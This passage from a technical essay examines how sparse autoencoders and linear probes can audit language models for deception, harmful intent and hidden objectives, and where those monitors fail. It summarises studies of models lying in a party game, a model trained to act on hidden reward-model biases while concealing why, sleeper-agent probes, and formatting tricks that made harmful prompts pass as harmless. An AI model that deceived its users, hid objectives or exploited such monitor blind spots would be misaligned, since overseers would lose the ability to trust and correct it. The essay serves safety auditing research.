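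Checking them is much harder because it involves measuring each latent's recall, which two groups independently found expensive. Gao and colleagues, who treat this recall as the precision of the explanation, say that evaluating it with GPT-4 as the judge is extremely expensive. They therefore used short word patterns instead, which they admit capture only very simple latents.

Turner, Jermyn and Batson, also in the Anthropic updates, call the same quantity the latent's sensitivity. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, so that they could check whether the concept's latent fired on the relevant ones. For the Golden Gate Bridge, 20 million tokens of text didn't contain enough relevant snippets to measure sensitivity.

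A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would turn up about 0.02 times in a sample of 20 million tokens, and collecting 100 examples would mean searching about 100 billion. An auditor could greatly reduce this work by searching for keywords first or checking many concepts in one pass. But keyword searches work best for concepts with names, and the concepts that most worry an auditor often have none. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2024 that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations of a whole dictionary were valid.

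### Too expensive or impossible in principle

The arguments so far concern the amount of compute a complete list would require, which can fall. A different claim is that no amount of compute would be enough, because the activations don't contain the information needed to separate the features.

A complete list of concepts is infeasible in the simple case where two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an SAE can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Suppose the features have directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and fixed strengths. The activations then contain only the sum $v_1 + v_2$. One latent along the sum reconstructs it perfectly, and so does any pair of directions with the same sum. A wider dictionary or longer training on the same kind of data doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

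Dictionary learning can usually separate two common features, because somewhere in a trillion tokens one will appear without the other. Rare features are harder to separate. If a concept appears in only ten passages, those passages may well share a writing style, a file format and a source, and the training data then provides no way to distinguish the concept from these shared traits.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues more broadly that correlated inputs and alternative dictionaries that fit equally well can make it unclear which dictionary is the true one, even after a better design eliminates the activation shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty.

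These limits apply to learning from a given set of activations. A researcher who could write new text containing one feature without the other would get past them, but would first have to suspect that there were two features. By contrast, the curvature that Zaher and colleagues measured only slows the gains from extra width.

### Whether there is a fixed list to complete

Both the cost estimates and the impossibility results depend on the assumption that a model has a definite set of features, which a dictionary either finds or misses. Critics call the strongest version the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a model represents is a direction in its activations and that a person can understand each direction on its own. A large enough catalogue of these directions would then describe the model completely.

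There is plenty of evidence that models represent many things as directions. It doesn't follow that they represent everything this way, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

One reason is that concepts have no natural unit. "Dog" could be one concept or a family of breeds, and if "greyhound" also counts, "greyhound on a beach" might too. The number of latents already depends on the resolution of the dictionary, and it isn't obvious that any one resolution is natural to the model. Continuous features make this worse because, as Olah points out, counting every direction on a feature manifold as a feature would give an infinite list.

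Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. For example, a computer program often uses a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the input or output. If a language model has a similar direction, researchers may never be able to tell what it does from the texts on which its latent fires most strongly.

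A model could act on something it doesn't explicitly represent, which is the most troubling possibility for an auditor. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program that searches millions of positions may choose a move because of the result of the whole search, without storing the reason anywhere. Bacteria behave in many ways as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, yet presumably nothing inside them represents that goal. A model could likewise behave deceptively because of many small habits, none of which is about deception. A complete catalogue of its features would then have no entry for "deceive the user", and an auditor could not treat the missing entry as evidence that the model doesn't deceive.

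It is unclear how much of this applies to current language models. The examples come from other kinds of system, and nobody has measured what share of a model's behaviour depends on tacit representation. A model that reasons about deceiving someone may well represent that plan explicitly at some point, and a dictionary could then find it. SAEs could also still be useful even if the strong feature hypothesis is false, since finding an example of a dangerous feature doesn't require all features to be of the same kind. Templeton and colleagues themselves wonder, in a parenthesis, whether getting "all the features" is the right frame.

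More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a complete list, and new text or experiments on the model might separate features that always occur together. Neither would make an ill-defined list well defined. An auditor can avoid the problem of definition by choosing a set of concepts in advance and counting how many have latents, as Templeton and colleagues did with the London boroughs. But that set can't include concepts that nobody has thought to name, which a complete list was meant to reveal.

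## Training dictionaries on chosen data to find rare concepts

Training a dictionary that covers every concept may be infeasible, but an auditor worried about one subject can choose training text in which that subject is more common. This helps because whether an SAE learns a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's own training text.

Suppose a virology concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text but once in a thousand tokens of virology papers. The rule is that an SAE has an even chance of learning a concept whose frequency is about one over the number of alive latents. By this rule, an SAE trained on web text would need about a billion alive latents, while one trained on the papers would need about a thousand. To train on 10,000 occurrences of the concept, the first SAE would need 10 trillion tokens and the second only 10 million.

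A dictionary of a thousand latents would be too small in practice, because it would tend to mix correlated features. But even 16,000 latents should be enough for most concepts that occur more than once per 16,000 tokens of the papers.

The auditor can also keep the web text and mix papers into it. If papers make up a share $q$ of the training text, the concept's frequency in the mix is about $q/1000$. The threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was about one in 12 million, which the concept reaches when $q$ is one in 12,000. In a training set of 40 billion tokens, that share is 3.3 million tokens, or a few hundred papers.

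All this assumes that the model represents the concept clearly and that only the SAE lacks examples, which the Claude results left open.

### Refusals in web text and in chats

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, using different text for each. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used conversations with chatbots.

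They then looked for the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar Pile latent seemed to respond to harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb". In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

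An SAE trained on chats using the *base* model, the version before chat training, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE. So for this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The result comes from one small model and one SAE per collection, but it is more direct evidence than Peng and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia with other text.

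The specialised SAE explained more of the variance than the Pile SAE on chats (81% versus 75%), but less on the Pile (74% versus 81%).

### Adding text to a general mix

Anthropic had tried a milder version on Claude 3 Sonnet and described the work in an informal note in September 2024. It found few latents specific to biological weapons in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The most relevant latents were about resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

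The researchers wrote synthetic text about biological weapons and added it to the SAE's training mix. Afterwards, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important latent responded to the dispersal of viral particles. The note doesn't give the share of synthetic text, the number of new latents or the effect on other subjects. If the arithmetic for the virology papers is roughly right, a very small share could be enough, and the SAE might cover other subjects almost as well as before.

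### Starting from a few examples

An auditor may have only a handful of relevant passages. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, expand such a seed into a training set:

1. Collect a small seed, in one case 9,200 tokens of physics papers.
2. Search a large general collection for similar passages. The physics seed produced 13.9 million tokens of web text.
3. Continue training an existing general SAE on those passages. Here it was a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B.

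Each SAE was judged by how well Gemma predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations. At the same sparsity, the specialised SAEs did better than one that continued training on the whole web collection. Selecting the training text by matching words worked reasonably well on physics papers but badly on physics questions in another format. Dense retrieval, which compares passages by their embeddings, worked on both. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved the results on papers but worsened them on questions, probably because the SAE had learned the style of the papers.

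To look for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten next tokens that each latent promotes most. Many more of the rare physics tokens appeared on at least one list after specialised training. This is encouraging, but a latent can promote a rare word without detecting a rare concept with good recall.

They also changed the loss, because even within physics an average is mostly about common things. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on item $i$ in a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

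$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

where a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst items. Take 99 items with a loss of 1 and a single item with a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04, and the bad item has 1% of the weight in the update. At $t=1$, the tilted loss is 1.43 and the bad item has 36% of the weight. At $t=10$, the tilted loss is 4.54 and the bad item has practically all of it.

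Muhamed and colleagues used far larger values, 500 and a billion. Their latents covered more rare tokens and fired more broadly, which improved recall but somewhat reduced precision. Presumably the tilt also gives extra weight to text that is hard to reconstruct for uninteresting reasons, such as garbled characters.

Their practical test used Pythia-70M and a classifier that separates professors from nurses. The classifier was trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing the latents responsible raised accuracy on its worst-classified group from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with specialised ones. But when the researchers retrained the classifier, the scores were 89.0% and 89.5% respectively, so the specialised SAEs had almost no advantage left. Gender is also a very common concept, which makes this a strange test of finding rare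 ones.

In a more informative variant of the experiment, the researchers cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width to imitate a dictionary with missing latents. After they retrained the classifier, its accuracy on the worst group was 57.1% with the cut SAEs, and 88.5% when the cut SAEs were first trained further on text retrieved using five biographies. Training on chosen text can evidently restore a lot of what a narrow dictionary lacks.

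### A dictionary for medicine

*Resurrecting the Salmon* trains SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B from scratch on a single domain, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance on this text than the general Gemma Scope ones. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. The example latents from a general dictionary on the same text were mostly about ordinary words, such as "often" and "used", though one concerned medical imaging.

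A general SAE would be expected to lose this comparison, and the test had other weaknesses. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so they represent little other medical writing. The label evaluation used 49 million tokens from the 50-million-token dataset that supplied the training text, so it can't measure how well the latents work on new text. The widest dictionary had about a million latents but only 47 training tokens per latent, compared with 2,500 for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary.

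The paper goes too far in concluding that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Medicine has a long tail of its own, and a disease that appears once in the 50 million tokens is still too rare for the SAE to learn.

A domain can probably also be too narrow. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one commenter guesses that an SAE trained only on refusals would split them into niche combinations, because it would have many latents and few concepts to represent.

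### What the dictionary loses elsewhere

The best measurements of the losses come from Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They started with a general SAE for Qwen2.5-7B that explained 71.9% of the variance on general web text and adapted it to each of three domains using a billion tokens.

Full fine-tuning changes all the SAE's weights. The paper's own method instead freezes the general SAE and trains a second one, with only 1,024 latents, to predict the first one's reconstruction error on the domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

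| Domain | Original SAE | With 1,024 added latents | After full fine-tuning | General text after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |

Full fine-tuning gave the best results on each domain but made results on general text much worse. With the added latents, variance explained on general text stayed between 71.7% and 71.9%. Adding the latents for all three domains at once lowered it only to about 71%.

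The added latents seemed to be new. For example, one responded to hydrogen chemistry, while the most similar latent in the general SAE concerned personal relationships. Freezing the general SAE also makes auditing easier, because its latents fire exactly where they did before and don't need to be checked again.

However, training the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and 100 million tokens is a lot of text for a rare subject.

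### Subjects nobody thought to sample

If an auditor could name a thousand risky subjects, they would need about a million latents at 1,024 per subject, a thousandth of the billion-latent dictionary. Compute would then matter much less than the list of subjects, which leaves out any risk nobody has anticipated. The search can also miss concepts within a listed subject. Muhamed and colleagues warn that unrepresentative seed examples can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts, so an SAE built from examples of three kinds of fraud may miss a fourth.

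Some methods don't require choosing a subject in advance. The tilted loss gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. Muhamed and colleagues tried it without a chosen domain on a model trained on children's stories. It lowered the error on rare tokens, but the dictionary had only 64 latents. Another option is to select text for variety. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a common way to do this, farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already selected.

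Neither method helps if the concept isn't in the pool of text, which is likely for a very rare one.

### Synthetic prompts for rare behaviour

Searching is especially unlikely to work for behaviour that a model almost never shows. A search for deception will find novels and news reports about people who deceive, but the auditor wants the activations of a model that is deceiving its user. Synthetic prompts could supply such examples, as they did for biological weapons, but it is unclear whether the resulting latents would fire in real use.

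If all the synthetic examples share a style, the SAE can learn a single latent for the concept and the style together. Suppose the two are perpendicular directions of length 1 that always occur together in the synthetic text. A latent that points along their sum fires at 1.41 on that text. Its input is only 0.71 on a real case that has the concept but not the style, and it is also 0.71 on harmless text written in the same style. With a firing threshold of 1, the latent would miss the real case, and with a threshold of 0.5, it would fire on both.

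An auditor can reduce this problem by adding harmless text in the same style and examples of the concept in other styles, but this works only for the differences the auditor thinks of. Automatic selection has a related difficulty. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high reward scores and 1,000 with low ones as SAE training text, and cautions that the score is a proxy for good reasoning. As the title suggests, a latent that separates the two groups might respond to whether a solution is complete.

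Some evidence suggests that synthetic and real text behave differently. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tested classifiers for harmful biology prompts, using SAEs trained with extra biology text. On synthetic test prompts, latents did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better, when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. On the prompts labelled "human", using only the last token worked better, so tuning the classifier on synthetic prompts would have led to the wrong choice for the human ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* similarly found that Gemma 2 latents related to whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

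Text generated by the model itself might better reflect what the model represents. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on such text were more stable across random seeds than SAEs trained on instruction datasets, though the difference was smaller when compared with web text. But the model's ordinary output still contains few examples of rare behaviours.

The dictionary can also guide the writing of synthetic examples. To improve a language model's training data, *Less is Enough* (2026) identifies latents that are relevant to a task but inactive in a dataset, and generates examples that activate them. Its error analysis includes a term for the gap between synthetic and real text, which depends on how people prompt for the examples and filter them. For an auditor, a more basic limitation is that the method can't target a latent that the dictionary doesn't have.

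One way to test a latent learned from synthetic prompts is to measure its recall on real cases that weren't used to write those prompts. Comparing a dictionary trained on synthetic text with one trained on real text would be less conclusive, because Paulo and Belrose found many mismatches even between dictionaries trained on the same data. For biological weapons or fraud, an auditor may be able to collect real cases. If nobody has yet observed a behaviour outside synthetic prompts, there are no real cases to test on, so the latent's recall in real use remains unknown.

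## What the absence of a signal can prove in a safety audit

Suppose an auditor runs a model on 10,000 inputs while watching a latent labelled "deception". The latent never fires, so the auditor concludes that the model does not represent deception, either on these inputs or in ordinary use. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The dictionary has a latent for deception.
2. The label is on the right latent.
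3. The latent fires whenever the model represents deception.
4. The audit inputs resemble the inputs the model gets in real use.

The long tail makes it doubtful that the dictionary has a latent for rarer kinds of deception. It also makes a wrong label more likely, because the closest latent may be one about betrayal in novels. Even a correctly labeled deception latent may not always fire, since absorption can cause a latent for phishing emails to fire in its place. Whether the inputs are realistic depends on the audit, not the dictionary, so even a perfect dictionary would not solve the problem of a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

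Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is about what the model represents, not what it does. Templeton and colleagues, in their Transformer Circuits Thread paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. An active deception latent therefore doesn't prove that the model is lying. Nor does an inactive one prove that it is honest, because a model could deceive through habits it never represents as deception.

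### An upper bound from finding nothing

If a perfect detector finds no deception in $n$ inputs, deception is probably rare, and we can calculate how rare. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which deception occurs, and suppose the inputs are independent random draws from real use. The probability of seeing no case is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

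$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who sees no deception in 10,000 inputs can put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its rate. If deception were any more common, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none.

A real detector misses some cases. If its recall is $r$, an input produces a true detection with probability $rp$, so the bound applies to $rp$ and the bound on $p$ itself is

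$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{rn}$$

If a detector catches 60% of deceptive answers and flags none across 10,000 inputs, the upper bound on the rate of deceptive answers is 5 in 10,000. For a model that answers 10 million requests a day, this still allows 5,000 deceptive answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 5 million inputs without a detection.

The auditor also has to estimate $r$. If the latent fires on 30 of 50 known cases, its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 45%. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty raises the bound from 5 to about 8 in 10,000. The bound assumes the inputs are independent, so 10,000 paraphrases of one scenario are closer to a single test than to 10,000.

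### When more inputs don't help

The formula assumes that the detector misses each case independently and with the same probability. Under absorption, the detector may miss the same kind of case every time. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma-2-2B did not activate on "short", and testing it on more instances of the word would not change that.

Suppose deception comes in several kinds, where kind $j$ occurs on a share $p_j$ of inputs and the detector has recall $r_j$ on it. Finding nothing in $n$ inputs then gives only

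$$\sum_j r_j\, p_j \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

For any one kind $j$, the bound on $p_j$ is $3/(r_j n)$. If $r_j$ is zero, there is no bound, however large $n$ is. The same is true of a concept that has no latent.

For example, an auditor tests a deception latent on labelled cases of deception, 10% of which are phishing emails. The latent fires on none of the phishing emails and on 90% of the other cases, so its overall recall is 81%. After 100,000 inputs without a detection, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.7 in 100,000 on the rate of deception. But if 1% of the inputs are phishing emails and there is no other deception, the audit contained about 1,000 cases and the latent missed them all. The true rate is then 270 times the upper bound. With 10 million inputs, the bound would be a hundred times lower and even further from the true rate.

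Absorption alone doesn't invalidate the formula. If the labelled cases were a random sample of the deception that occurs in real use, an overall recall of 81% would be the right number, and the bound would hold even though all the misses were of one kind. But such a sample is hard to get. If deception occurs once in 10,000 conversations, someone who reads 10,000 random conversations will find about one case. So auditors use cases they wrote or collected, and the mix of kinds in those cases can differ greatly from the mix in real use.

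### Silent deception latents

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at what latents with deception labels do while a model lies. They gave models the transcript of an invented party game in which the model secretly leads one side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

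In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the examples. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned deception-related latents down to their minimum, and the model still lied about its role.

This is a counterexample to the auditor's inference, but it doesn't show which premise failed. The labels may have been wrong, other latents may have absorbed the concept, or the model may have represented the lie as a move in a game. A linear probe could have shown whether the activations contained the information, but the paper doesn't report one. The paper describes its findings as preliminary, and some models played as few as two games.

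The second experiment looks better for SAEs. A Llama model responded to 149 prompts about insider trading, and patterns across many unlabelled latents separated the responses that made the trade from the refusals. However, the latents that differed most concerned topics such as financial transactions and code for executing trades, so the patterns may only have detected that a trade was taking place.

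### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

A researcher needs to test a linear probe on the same activations to judge whether a latent is a poor detector or the concept is just hard to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this comparison for harmful intent in user requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

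The classifiers' training set had 4,046 prompts, including harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). The shifted test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. It also included harmless tasks that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

| Detector | On familiar data | On shifted data |
|---|---|---|
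| Linear probe on activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Best single latent | Couldn't fit the training set | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The comparison slightly favored the probes, because the researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental patterns from the data. In an early version of the data, for example, only the harmless examples contained questions.

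Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after this and several other negative results. They don't know why the latents did worse. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe detects it through a combination of many other concepts.

Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary is complete, because even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalize better than ordinary probes. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of coverage. But an auditor who relies on a single latent being inactive needs that latent to be a good detector, and the one for harmful intent wasn't.

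### Latents and probes on 113 tasks

Harmful intent is only one concept, so the result may not hold for others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on the 113 tasks mentioned earlier and scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

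For each of 113 tasks, researchers in one study used validation data to pick the best method, first from five kinds of ordinary classifier and then from the same five plus SAE probes. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the choices slightly lowered the average score on the final test. SAE probes also didn't help when one class was much rarer than the other.

They then tested eight tasks on shifted data, where ordinary probes again did better overall. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. An auditor using this latent to search French text would miss the phrase, no matter how many documents they searched.

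An auditor needs the detector's recall at a particular threshold to calculate the bound, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that this recall is high. A detector can rank most true cases above most false ones and still miss many true cases because its threshold is too high.

Later work has mostly found the same gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so bad labels can't explain the gap there. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beats older SAEs on SAEBench's probing tests but is only marginally better than they are across the 113 tasks. Better designs may still close the gap, but they haven't yet.

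### Results that favour SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a task where a latent had an advantage over a probe. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of its labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did.

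Unlike the probe, the latent was not trained on the wrong labels. But the two detectors had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate than the probe on correctly labeled sentences. The latent is most useful for checking the labels.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a stronger result in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, the Anthropic note on harmful biology prompts. They translated some test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encoded others in base64. On these prompts, a classifier using SAE latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations. This is the opposite of the "living room" result, perhaps because the classifier could use many latents and the SAE's training text was 90% biology.

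The baseline may have been too weak. The SAE classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Doing the same with raw activations works poorly because a single number in an activation vector usually has no meaning by itself. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used these highest values beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to attend to. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that the positive and negative results need not conflict, since the studies differ in how they choose latents, combine tokens and build baselines.

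The Anthropic note also reports that a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents. So an audit could find every relevant latent inactive and still miss the information because it remained in the error.

### Probes also have blind spots

These comparisons might suggest that an auditor should just use probes. But a probe can also miss one kind of case every time. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained lie detectors on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the results for Gemma-2-27B, using the same kind of linear classifier on activations and on SAE latents:

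| What the model lies about | AUC, activations | AUC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Answers to hazardous quiz questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The AUC scores in the two columns are similarly poor. The recall of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, since an AUC of 0.67 implies that the detector also flags many honest answers.

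On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a linear probe at the deeper of two layers caught 99% of the lies in the first row and practically none of those in the last. Its AUC on those in the last row was 0.13, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. If an auditor had tested this probe only on the first kind of lie, the $3/(rn)$ formula would have given a tight bound that was worthless for the last kind.

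The activations did contain usable information. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, and trained new probes on the activations at the end of that exchange. When trained on examples of the same kind of lie, these probes had an AUC of 0.95 on the Mistral model's lies about hazardous knowledge. The original probe had apparently learned a direction that works for some lies and reverses for others. Moustafa and colleagues note that their training data was synthetic and quite different from the test prompts, which probably made the transfer worse.

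New combinations of concepts can also cause failures. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trains a probe on data where concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, then tests it on concepts 1 and 3 together. The paper reports that linear probes fail on such combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions, and that SAEs fail too. It argues for better sparse coding methods instead of a return to probes.

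People may also look for blind spots on purpose. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues noticed that their training data linked academic formatting with harmless requests. They added instructions about details such as word counts and abstracts to 300 harmful prompts, and both the SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier then rated almost all of them harmless. Anthropic recommends testing low-compute monitors built on a model's activations with adaptive red-teaming, in which testers keep changing their attacks in response to the detector, before anyone trusts the measured performance.

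### Strengthening a negative finding

An auditor can watch a group of latents instead of one. This helps with splitting, because the uppercase and lowercase "L" latents together catch cases that each misses alone, and the group of about 20 latents did much better on harmful intent than any single one. It helps less with absorption, because the auditor would have to know that the latent for "short" belongs in a group about the letter S, and each added latent can bring more false alarms.

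A more systematic version adds up how much *all* the active latents contribute along the direction of a linear probe. This would catch "short", because the absorbing latent supplies the S direction. But that sum equals the probe's output on the SAE's reconstruction, up to a constant. An auditor who already has the probe should probably apply it to the original activations, which contain more information.

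Probes are therefore a sensible addition for any concept the auditor can name in advance. They take little compute, and when a probe fires and the latent doesn't, it exposes a gap in the latent's coverage. If each detector misses 20% of cases and the misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. But the misses may well be correlated, since both detectors could fail on the same unfamiliar language or kind of lie.

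The most useful change would be to report recall for each kind of case alongside every negative finding. Suppose an auditor ran the SAE detector for Gemma-2-27B on 10,000 real conversations, had people check every alarm and confirmed no lies. The upper bound on the rate of lies that the model tells about itself on instruction would be 3.5 in 10,000, given a recall of 0.86. For denials of hazardous knowledge, where recall is only 0.13, the bound would be 23 in 10,000. The report should give no bound for kinds of lie that nobody had tested.

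Even these numbers are valid only if recall on the test cases carries over to real cases of the same kind. An auditor who doubts this can divide the cases further, such as by language or length, and use the lowest recall found in any group. This gives a weaker bound, but it depends less on guessing the mix of cases in real use.

### What a probe needs

Peng and colleagues point out in *Position* that the large negative results on SAEs all concern concepts named in advance. In one of these, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that four simple baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE. All four baselines require someone to specify the concept first.

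A probe can sometimes detect a behaviour without labelled examples of that exact behaviour. Anthropic trained linear probes to recognize when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, was about to misbehave. The training sets were small and generic, and required no special knowledge of that model. This is encouraging, but the Mistral results show that a probe trained on general examples of lying can do badly on a particular kind of lie.

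Collecting more data may not be enough if the labels fit two explanations equally well. Marks describes a model that might report either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks the human believes is correct. On every question where the human is right, both mechanisms produce the same answer. A probe trained on those questions could learn either one, and measuring its recall on similar questions wouldn't reveal which.

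Marks thinks interpretability could help here, because a person can inspect the latents behind a classifier and discard those that track the wrong thing. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating the right data as into interpretability. In Marks's example, that would mean finding questions that the human gets wrong and the auditor knows the right answer to.

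## Finding unexpected problems with an incomplete dictionary

An auditor who wants to find problems, rather than rule one out, can use a detector that misses most cases. The latent-based lie detector for Gemma-2-27B caught only 13% of the model's denials of hazardous knowledge. But if an audit contains 20 such lies and the misses are independent, the chance that the detector fires on at least one is $1 - 0.87^{20}$, or about 94%. One firing is enough reason for the auditor to read the transcript, which can provide more evidence, as can further tests.

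A concept with no latent still can't produce a lead, and a large dictionary produces many false leads. Suppose the auditor compares 16,384 latents between transcripts that went wrong and transcripts that didn't, and keeps every latent whose difference would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. About 800 latents would pass even if none were related to the problem. Retesting those on fresh transcripts would leave about 40, and a third round would leave about two.

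### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In *Position*, Peng and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the bad results on concepts named in advance with several good results. The bad results include steering as well as detection. Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering the user. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning both worked better than turning up a latent.

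SAEs did well in tests where the task was to find the relevant concept. To learn what makes people engage with news headlines, Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach, applied to the human ratings used to train chatbots, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

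The other main example is from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions confirmed this.

Peng and colleagues argue that gaps in a latent do less harm when looking for unexpected problems than in detection, because once the concept has a name, people can label the data for it directly and stop using the latent. This argument holds for false leads, but labelling can't recover a concept that never had a latent. The evidence is also fairly thin. It rests mainly on two examples, and Movva is an author of both the headline study and the position paper. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the most important problems may involve concepts people can already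 name.

### A hidden objective

Auditing games test discovery more directly, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a planted objective. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a Haiku 3.5 version of this model. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Later training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided recommending doctors.

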